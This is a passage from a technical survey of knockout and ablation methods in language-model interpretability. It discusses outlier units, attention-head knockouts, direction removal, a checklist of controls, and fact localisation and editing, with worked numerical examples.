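In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) consider this conclusion flawed. In some models, a few outlier units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. A method that looks for differences in activation could easily select these units. Zeroing them can severely damage a model's performance on any task, as happens with massive activations, and even storing their values imprecisely can do serious harm. The damage to language might therefore come from zeroing outliers rather than from disabling a language network.

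This is a plausible alternative explanation, but large activations alone don't guarantee that a significance test will select a unit. A t-test, for example, computes

t = (difference between the two means) / (standard error of that difference)

Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of t by 20, so t stays the same. But an outlier unit whose activations barely vary has a small standard error, so even a slight but consistent difference between sentences and non-words could give it a high t. Researchers would have to check in each model whether the selected units included such outliers.

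Comparing the selected units with random ones would not rule out Hanna and colleagues' explanation. A random control set containing 1 percent of a model's units has a 99 percent chance of missing any particular outlier, so removing the selected units could do more damage simply because they include one. A better control would use units with similarly large activations. The experiment would also need non-language tasks, since removing a general-purpose outlier should harm arithmetic as well as grammar.

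*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) extended the method to reasoning about other minds and to mathematical tasks in 11 language models and 5 vision-language models. It compared the selected units with random units and with the least active ones. The comparison with the least active units doesn't address the outlier objection either, because those units differ most from outliers. AlKhamissi and colleagues' own attempt to extend the method to reasoning had mixed results, according to Han and colleagues.

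Han and colleagues' results partly address the objection. They selected language neurons by attribution, which requires a neuron to affect the answer as well as vary in activation. They then replaced each neuron's activation with a value from a partner prompt instead of zero. If those neurons had been general-purpose outliers, knocking them out should have harmed reasoning too, but accuracy in other domains fell by less than half a point. This is good evidence that some neurons are specific to language, but it doesn't show that AlKhamissi and colleagues' method found them.

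Hanna and colleagues also looked for a language network by comparing circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The circuits were for five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five functional tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Each circuit was the smallest set of top-scoring connections between heads and MLP layers that preserved at least 85 percent of the model's performance in a keep-only test.

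If the models had a single language network, circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily. Their median overlap was only 0.15, compared with 0.11 between formal and functional tasks. Differences in circuit size limit how high these overlaps can be. On average, the smallest circuit contained 0.71 percent of the model's connections and the Colored Objects circuit contained 3.00 percent, so their overlap would be 0.24 even if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger one.

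Hanna and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other tasks. Formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional tasks, and functional circuits showed the reverse pattern. This suggests that formal tasks share some mechanisms even though their circuits consist mostly of different connections.

Han and colleagues found a much sharper division. Their language tasks had an average neuron overlap of 9.9 percent with each other and 1.0 percent with tasks in other domains. Some of the difference between the studies may come from the size of the components they examined. A connection from an MLP layer combines the outputs of thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same connection while relying on different neurons in that layer. The choice of tasks probably also contributes. Three of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks test whether a determiner agrees with its noun,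 whereas Hanna and colleagues' five formal tasks are more varied.

### One head among four

Testing several group sizes in the same model can show whether a group is larger than it needs to be. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) did this with attention heads in *Confidence Without Cause*, a study of why irrelevant details affect a model's confidence in physics problems.

They wrote families of four prompts that pose the same problem and differ only in one irrelevant number. In one family, an object of 2.0 kg moves at 6.0 m/s, and the model has to give its kinetic energy. The prompt also mentions the floor area of the laboratory, which is 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the right answer, 36 J, every time, but its log-probability for that answer fell by 1.03 nats between the first version and the last. (A nat is the unit of natural-log probability.)

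The researchers defined a family's sensitivity, S, as the largest drop in this log-probability from the base version to any of the other three. A model that ignored the irrelevant number would have an S of 0. To measure the effect of a knockout, they computed

recovery = (S before the knockout − S after it) / S before the knockout

A recovery of 0 means the knockout changed nothing, and 1 means it removed the drop exactly. If S falls from 4 nats to 1, recovery is 0.75.

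The knockout tests used 20 families in which Qwen was strongly sensitive and the irrelevant number had the same units as the answer. The main knockout targeted heads 11, 13, 24 and 26 in layer 16 of 28.

| Intervention | Mean recovery |
|---|---|
| Four heads in layer 16 | 1.870 |
| Head 11 in layer 16 | 1.848 |
| Head 26 in layer 16 | 0.223 |
| Head 11 in layer 15 | 0.540 |
| Head 11 in layer 17 | −0.049 |
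| The same knockout in layer 10 | 0.374 |
| Random disturbances of equal size in layer 16 | 0.021 |

Head 11 accounted for nearly the whole effect, so the group of four heads was clearly larger than it needed to be. Every subset of the four that included head 11 had a recovery between 1.71 and 2.01, and no subset without it exceeded 0.24. The researchers subtract 1.848 from 1.870 and assign the remaining 0.022 to the other three heads together. Since head 26 alone reaches 0.223, that subtraction understates the effect the others can have by themselves.

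A recovery of 1.87 isn't the same as removing the sensitivity. At that value, an S of 4 nats becomes

4 × (1 − 1.87) ≈ −3.5

The correct answer is then at least 3.5 nats less likely in the base version than in each of the others. The model still responds to the irrelevant number, but in the opposite direction. Mishra and colleagues also report an average of 0.969 with each family capped at 1, which hides this reversal. The paper doesn't specify what value replaced a head's output, so it's hard to tell how much of the reversal comes from the replacement.

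Accuracy on 40 other families went from 0.700 to 0.713 under the four-head knockout, so the knockout did not simply damage the model. It also had a larger effect than the random disturbances in all 20 families, but those disturbances are a weak control because most random changes to a large vector have little to do with the answer. Knocking out heads in layer 10 gave a much higher baseline than the random disturbances, with a recovery of 0.374, though this was still far below the four-head knockout's 1.870.

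Mishra and colleagues describe the effect as one layer wide because head 11 had much less effect in layers 15 and 17. But head numbers are only labels, and head 11 in layer 15 has its own weights and need not behave like head 11 in layer 16. Their sweep from layer 10 to layer 22 tested one head per layer, so it could have missed an important head with another number. The strong result for head 11 in layer 16 stands, but ruling out the neighbouring layers would require testing all their heads.

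Replacing the whole residual stream in layer 16 at the last prompt token gave a recovery of only 0.108. A larger replacement at one position can therefore have less effect than removing a well-chosen head. However, the two interventions acted on different positions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

The finding may not extend far beyond these problems and this model. The four heads also mattered in five new problem families that contained a different kind of irrelevant quantity, but recovery was below 0.35 in four of five families that only changed the units of the given quantity. A similar knockout in Llama-3.1-8B had a mean recovery of 1.748, with a 95 percent interval from −3.461 to 6.653, which is too wide to support any conclusion. In a DeepSeek reasoning model, recovery was 0.086.

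### Removing a direction

Sometimes no head or neuron is the right target because many of them write the same information. Researchers can then remove a direction from the activation instead. If h is the activation and v is a vector of length 1 that points in the chosen direction, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.05 along a direction v, for a total of 5. Knocking out one neuron leaves 4.95, a change of 1 percent. Removing the direction leaves 0, regardless of which neurons contributed to it.

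In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) found a large difference between knocking out a single unit and removing the corresponding direction from the layer's output. He trained a 125-million-parameter language model in which some MLP units multiply two values between 0 and 1, so each expresses a rule such as "A and B" or "A but not B". One unit in the first layer distinguished common function words and punctuation from content words. Knocking it out changed the model's next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats. Removing the direction for the same distinction from the layer's output increased the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. For the direction corresponding to a unit that tracked sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

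Oskin concludes that knocking out single units in a redundant network systematically understates their importance. The argument applies to ordinary transformers too, but the measurements come from one small model with an unusual MLP. The ratios also depend on comparison with random directions, which are an easy control. A random direction in d dimensions contains on average 1/d of the total variance, while a direction that separates function words from content words may contain far more. Some of the 148-fold difference could therefore reflect how much activity the intervention removed. The location of the damage is more specific evidence. For the first direction, damage was 1.6 times as high at function words, a modest concentration. The sentence-boundary direction showed a stronger concentration, at 4.2 times.

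Removing a direction is also a form of zero ablation, since it sets the activation's component along v to zero, so it too can take away a constant that later layers rely on. To keep the average μ and remove only the variation, a researcher can use

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · v) v

A direction that predicts a behaviour does not necessarily control it. Mishra and colleagues trained a classifier on Qwen's residual stream to predict which physics problems were sensitive to irrelevant numbers. When they added the classifier's direction to the activations for 30 stable problems, only 37 percent became sensitive, even at twice the normal scale. Copying whole activations from sensitive problems worked more reliably, increasing S by at least 0.3 nats in 86 of 100 pairs, which means that much of what drives the behaviour lies outside the classifier's direction.

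Sparse autoencoders learn a large set of directions, called features, without being given a target behaviour. A few features at a time approximately reconstruct an activation. Li and Subramani repeated their experiment with such features in Gemma 2 2B. Feature circuits had an average reuse of 17.3 percent, compared with 9.4 percent for neuron circuits in the same model, and most of that gain came from addition. They were about as specific and as necessary as neuron circuits, but needed only about a tenth as many units (226 instead of 2,242). These knockouts may miss some information, because they left unchanged the part of the activation that the features couldn't reconstruct. At one layer, that part contained about half of the variance.

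Features also help explain why removing the IOI neuron circuit had no effect. When Li and Subramani knocked out the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the IOI prompts, accuracy stayed at 100 percent. When they instead knocked out each prompt's highest-scoring features, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats. They infer that the recurring features represent the shared sentence template, while the features that select the right name vary by prompt.

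## What must be checked before a knockout supports a causal claim?

Performance can fall after a knockout for reasons unrelated to the function under study. The code may have overwritten the wrong activations, for example, or any change of the same size might have lowered performance as much. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang tested for several such errors in GPT-2 small and found that most of the checks changed the conclusion.

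### An audit of head knockouts in GPT-2 small

Huang started from existing code that was meant to zero one attention head but instead removed part of every head's contribution. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers at every position. The model joins them into a list of 768 and multiplies the list by an output matrix, and attention adds the result to the stream. Each number in the result can depend on all 12 heads. The code zeroed 64 numbers after this multiplication, but knocking out one head requires zeroing that head's 64 numbers before it.

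Suppose a layer has two heads that output one number each, h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, and the matrix turns them into

(h₁ + h₂, h₁ − h₂) = (4, 2)

Zeroing h₁ before the multiplication gives (1, −1), which is the second head's contribution alone. Zeroing the first number after the multiplication gives (0, 2), which still includes a contribution from h₁ and has lost part of the contribution from h₂.

Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. Each prompt listed four random common words and then repeated the first three, and the model had to supply the fourth. Huang measured a head's effect as the drop in the correct word's log-probability after knocking out that head. Across all 144 heads, the two methods' effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Two random lists of five would also have no overlap 84 percent of the time, so the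 faulty code identified the important heads about as well as chance would.

This mistake is easy to miss because the faulty code does change the model's output. Huang therefore wrote automatic tests, which confirm that the correct method zeroes only the chosen head's activations and that the model's output is identical to the original after the intervention ends.

The choice of measure also mattered, because accuracy could miss damage from a knockout. GPT-2 small got 99.5 percent of the copying prompts right, but a knockout could lower the typical probability of the correct word from 0.44 to 0.29, a loss of 0.4 nats, and accuracy might not change. In a second task, which asked for the sum of two numbers from 1 to 20, the model got every problem wrong, so its accuracy could not fall.

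Huang split the 200 copying prompts into two halves and used the first to select the five heads with the largest effects. Four of them were in the first two layers and one was in the last. On the other half, knocking out one of these heads cost 0.412 nats on average. The average was 0.029 for heads drawn at random from the whole model and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five for each comparison and computed

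p = (k + 1) / (1,000 + 1)

where k is the number of sets that did at least as well as the selected heads. No set did in either comparison, so p was 0.001.

It is less clear whether the heads were specific to copying. Knocking them out also lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.27 nats, so the effects on the two tasks differed by 0.139. Random sets produced a difference at least that large often enough to give a p-value of 0.078. Huang then repeated the experiment once with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to reporting the result. The difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the difference was 0.492 and the p-value was 0.001.

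Arithmetic is also a weak control task here, because neither model can do it. A drop in the log-probability of an answer the model never gives doesn't show that the model has lost an ability. The DistilGPT2 result would be more convincing with a control task the model normally performs well.

Huang concludes that the five heads have a real effect on copying in GPT-2 small, but not that they are specific to copying or carry it out. The audit used only zero ablation and a single split of the data, and it measured the heads one at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when all five are removed together. Computing time is not a good reason to leave out the controls, since the main experiment took less than four minutes on one Apple M5 processor without a graphics card.

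### Eight checks

Huang's audit covers about half of the checks that a knockout needs. The others follow from the problems with replacement values, disturbance and self-repair.

| Check | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Verify which numbers the code overwrote | "This head matters", when the code changed a mixture of heads |
| Use a graded measure | "The knockout did nothing", when accuracy had no room to move |
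| Select and test on separate data | "This part stands out", when it only had the luckiest measurement |
| Compare with random units matched in number, type and layer | "These units are special", when any similar set does as much harm |
| Compare with random changes of equal size | "The model needs this content", when any disturbance of that size does as much harm |
| Test other tasks | "This part is for addition", when other abilities suffer equally |
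| Repeat with a second replacement value and several random draws | "The model needs this information", when the inserted value did the damage |
| Knock out suspected backups together with the part | "The model doesn't use this part", when another part made up for its loss |

The first check is whether the intervention was implemented correctly, because a faulty one can pass every later check. Its effect will recur on new data, and it may well do more harm than the same fault applied elsewhere. When a layer is skipped, the residual stream leaving it must equal the residual stream entering it.

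Separate data matter because the largest measured effect is usually partly due to chance. Suppose none of 144 heads has an effect, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The highest of the 144 measurements will be about 0.13 nats on average, but the same head will average zero on new data. This problem was minor in Huang's experiment, where the ranking of heads was almost identical in the two halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

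The two comparisons with random interventions answer different questions. Random units show how much harm the same operation does elsewhere in the model. They should match the selected units in number and type, because an MLP layer usually matters more than a head, and in layer, because early layers affect everything after them. A random change of equal size stays at the same place and alters only the content. If the knockout replaces A(x) with a′, the control instead writes in

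A(x) + |a′ − A(x)| · g / |g|

where g is a random vector. This moves the activation exactly as far as the knockout did, but in a random direction. Because random directions are an easy control, a stricter version gives g the same covariances as the part's real outputs, so that the change lies mostly in directions that the part uses.

A study of social reasoning shows why a knockout experiment needs both a control set and a wide range of tasks. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use the same units to reason about other people's minds and to understand implied meanings, such as irony. They compared activations on stories that required reasoning about beliefs or intentions with activations on control stories that did not. In each of 20 models, they then zeroed the units that differed most, up to 1 percent of the total.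 As a control, they zeroed an equal number of the units that differed least.

Zeroing the selected units lowered scores on tasks about other minds by 0.25 on the statistical model's scale. This was only 0.06 more than the drop in the control, which suggests that zeroing almost unresponsive units did about three quarters as much harm. On tasks about implied meaning, the drop was 0.30 and the excess over the control was 0.07. Both excesses were statistically credible, but a researcher who compared the damaged models only with the intact ones would have greatly overestimated the effect specific to the selected units.

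Tsvilodub and colleagues also found no credible fall on two general language benchmarks, though they could not establish that understanding of implied meaning suffered more than general language ability. In selected models, they also tested entity tracking, the ability to keep track of objects and where they are. Scores fell about as much as on the social tasks. A story about someone who moves a friend's keys requires both entity tracking and social reasoning. The units may therefore help the model follow what happened in a story, whether or not it involves anyone's beliefs. If the language benchmarks had been the only controls, the units would have looked much more specific to social reasoning.

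The replacement value can change both the damage a knockout does and the ranking of parts, so a causal claim needs results from at least two values, such as zero and the part's mean activation. A random replacement needs several draws. The controls need the same replacements.

Joint knockouts can reveal parts that oppose each other, as well as backups. Fakhar and Hilgetag traced the odd result in their game-playing network to a neuron that makes the agent do nothing. One connection excites this neuron, and the neuron's connection to itself inhibits it. Cutting only the inhibitory connection made the agent freeze, but cutting the exciting connection as well restored its score. To account for such interactions, they knocked parts out in random order, recorded how much the score changed with each removal, and averaged each part's changes over 1,000 orders to estimate its Shapley value. By this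 measure the neuron was the most important in the network, although silencing it alone had seemed almost harmless.

The same procedure for GPT-2 small's 144 heads would require 144,000 knockouts, each tested on many prompts. In larger models, testing a few suspected backups is more practical.

### The checks applied to one layer

Suppose a researcher reports that layer 14 of a 32-layer model performs two-digit addition, because zeroing it reduces accuracy from 96 percent to 0. The numbers are invented, but the problems are realistic.

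A check of the code shows that it zeroed the residual stream after layer 14 instead of the layer's contribution to it, which would ruin performance on any task. After the fix, accuracy falls to 41 percent, and the correct answer loses 1.9 nats of log-probability. The researcher had picked layer 14 because it had the largest effect of any layer on 200 problems. On 500 new problems, the loss is 1.6 nats. The table gives the results on new data for addition and three other tasks, with mean ablation using each task's own average.

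| Intervention | Addition | Subtraction | Copying a number | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero layer 14 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Zero another middle layer (average of 15) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Random change at layer 14, as large as zeroing it | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Replace layer 14 with its mean | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Replace another middle layer with its mean (average of 15) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
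| Resample layer 14 (average of 20 draws) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Replace layer 17 with its mean | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Replace layers 14 and 17 with their means | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Zeroing layer 14 harms addition about five times as much as zeroing the average middle layer, and more than zeroing any of the other 15. But with only 15 layers for comparison, the smallest p-value Huang's formula can give is 1/16, or about 0.06. A random change of equal size does a third as much harm as zeroing layer 14, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the result.

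The layer is not specific to addition, since knocking it out harms subtraction almost as much. It also harms number copying, which the researcher could have missed by relying on accuracy. Copying accuracy falls only from 100 to 98 percent, while the log-probability of the correct number falls by 0.9 nats.

Mean ablation restores most of the performance on copying, so copying depended mainly on something that layer 14 adds to every copying prompt. It also removes more than half the damage to addition, but the remaining 0.7 nats is seven times the average for other middle layers under the same replacement. Resampling also indicates that the part of the output that varies between prompts matters for arithmetic. Individual draws have a standard deviation of 0.4 nats, so a single draw could easily have given 0.6 or 1.4, but the average of 20 has a standard error of about 0.09.

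The joint test shows that the researcher can't attribute the function to layer 14 alone. Layer 17 seems almost irrelevant when removed by itself, but removing both layers raises the loss by 2.4 nats, three times the sum of their separate effects. If removing layer 14 with a different middle layer raises the loss by only about 0.8 nats, layer 17 is probably a backup for layer 14.

The results rule out several readings of the original claim, including that layer 14 is specific to addition and that no other layer can do its job. They are still consistent with a narrower claim that the part of layer 14's output that varies between prompts helps the model do arithmetic, and that layer 17 can partly make up for its loss. The table does not show that either layer adds numbers.

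### Necessary parts that don't compute the function

A part can be necessary because it supplies something the computation requires, such as a constant or a stable attention sink, or because it relays information without transforming it. Suppose an attention head copies the first number of a sum to the last position, where a later MLP adds it to the second number. Knocking out the head would ruin addition. If nothing else used that number at that position, the head could pass all eight checks even though it doesn't do the addition.

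*Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) likewise notes that showing a feature has a causal role doesn't identify the mechanism that processes it. Neuroscientists face this problem too. They commonly look for groups of neurons that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, but *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the value of this approach is disputed.

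The best-known demonstration used a microprocessor that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. They forced each of its 3,510 transistors permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the system could still draw the first frame of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

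Jonas and Kording found 1,560 transistors that stopped all three games when forced on, 200 that stopped two, and 186 that stopped only one. By the usual logic, some of the 186 would be "Donkey Kong transistors". They call this finding "grossly misleading", because transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program may use. Presumably the games run different instructions before their first frame, so a fault in one circuit can stop one game but not the others.

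Their counts also show how strongly apparent specificity depends on the number of control tasks. If they had tested only two of the three games, they would have found an average of about 129 transistors per game whose removal stopped that game but not the other. With all three games, the average falls to 62. More games would probably reduce it further, and the remaining transistors still wouldn't be specific to a game in any useful sense.

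Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if researchers could make the processor repeat a single operation, such as one kind of calculation. Researchers could also look for particular circuits, such as adders, if they had a theory that predicted them.

A microprocessor may be an unfair test of methods meant for networks. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) argues that artificial neural networks are a better test, because their units resemble neurons and learn their connections through training. Lindsay also considers it an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. Researchers who already know the answer may credit a method with finding it when their own knowledge guided them. To check the method, they should use its result to predict the outcome of a new experiment, then run that experiment.

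Fakhar and Hilgetag responded by knocking out parts jointly, but they accept that a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes, not what it computes. To learn why the agent froze, they had to examine the connections and activity of the neurons the method had identified.

Neither response makes it valid to infer from "the behaviour stops without this part" that "this part performs the behaviour", either in transformers or in the processor. The rate of misleading results could be quite different in the two systems, because transformers usually keep working when a single head is removed, whereas almost half of the processor's transistors were essential to every game.

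### Locating a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best way to change a fact is to edit the weights of the layer where it seems to be stored. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, could recall. They located each fact by causal tracing, which restores the original activations of a few layers at a time in a run with noise on the subject. To edit a fact, they mainly used ROME, which changes one MLP weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

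Across facts, the correlation between the tracing effect at a layer and the success of an edit there was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

They also tried a knockout in place of causal tracing, zeroing the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at the subject's tokens and measuring how much the correct answer's probability fell. The size of this drop predicted where an edit would succeed no better than causal tracing did.

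Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation in edit success for tracing to explain. Edit success varied more with ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, but the choice of layer explained 75.6 percent of that variation, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 75.8 percent. Results were similar for the 74 facts that tracing had placed in just a few layers, and erasing facts instead of replacing them made little difference. The largest gain from tracing, 3.2 percentage points, came from editing the model on the same kind of noisy input that tracing uses.

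Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, so an edit to a different layer can override what those layers contribute. They conclude only that causal tracing and choosing where to edit address different questions, not that causal tracing is wrong.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found an even weaker link for truthfulness. They studied Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and selected the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Shifting those heads' outputs by a standard method increased truthfulness much more than doing the same to random heads, which seemed to confirm the location. But when they used training to find the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to fine-tuning across all the heads.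 They also edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five worked about as well, and none of these five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

An edit can therefore succeed in a place that has no special connection with the behaviour, so a successful edit is only weak evidence for a knockout result. A failed edit wouldn't refute the result, because the editing method may be poor.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) offer a constructive reply to Hase and colleagues, arguing that researchers had located the wrong parts of the model. They agree that editing parts chosen for their effect on the output often works no better than editing the whole model. They argue that choosing parts this way favours those that extract a fact and put it into words over the earlier MLP layers that look it up. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they identified the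 lookup layers as those where a simple classifier's accuracy at reading the sport from the model's activations rose sharply.

They edited facts in two Gemma models and a Llama model, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Edits to the lookup layers held up better than other edits when the researchers asked about the facts in multiple-choice form. They also resisted relearning: after retraining on half of the original facts, a model recovered less of the other half than it did with other edits. Localization can therefore help with editing when it is based on a mechanism with predictable intermediate steps. A knockout scored only on the final answer doesn't provide information about those steps.

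The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Checking one localisation method against another shows only whether they agree. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing which parameters will store certain knowledge before the model sees the data, so researchers have a known answer to test against. Lindsay, by contrast, prefers systems that nobody yet understands. A planted location is better for measuring errors, but a method that succeeds there may not work as well on knowledge that a model has stored during ordinary training.

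### Finding out what a part computes

Counterfactual patching can help distinguish a supply, a relay and a part that carries the result. Suppose the prompt is 38 + 45, and a researcher replaces a part's activation with its value on another prompt. One such prompt, 48 + 35, has different numbers but the same total, 83. Another, 48 + 45, changes only the first number and has a total of 93. If the part carries only one piece of information and no other part carries it, the model should answer as follows.

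| What the part passes on | Answer with the value from 48 + 35 | Answer with the value from 48 + 45 |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 83 | 83 |
| The first number | 93 | 93 |
| The second number | 73 | 83 |
| The total | 83 | 93 |

For example, if the part relays the first number, the value from 48 + 35 makes the model add 48 and 45. A knockout would produce wrong answers in all four cases, so we couldn't use it to distinguish them.

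A part that passes on the total may only be relaying it, because an earlier layer could have done the addition. The researcher can check this by running the same test on the stream that enters the layer. If the incoming stream carries the two numbers but not their total, and the outgoing stream carries the total, the addition probably takes place in that layer. Results will seldom be as clean as those in the table, because real parts may carry several pieces of information and patched values can conflict with the rest of the run.

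A keep-only test adds evidence about whether a set of parts is sufficient. In the invented example, the researcher could keep layers 14 and 17 and the parts that supply them with the numbers, and replace everything else with means or resampled values. If the model still adds correctly, the kept set contains a complete route from the question to the answer, though the test doesn't show which part does the addition. If the model fails, the set may be missing only a part that supplies a constant or passes information along.

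Predicting specific errors is a more demanding test. Suppose the hypothesis is that layer 14 handles the carry from the units column to the tens. After a knockout, the model should answer 73 for 38 + 45, ten too low, but still answer 32 + 45 correctly. If all digits are equally likely, 45 percent of problems need such a carry, so accuracy should fall to about 55 percent, and nearly every wrong answer should be ten too low. General damage might also reduce accuracy to 55 percent, but it would cause errors of many sizes and affect problems without a carry.
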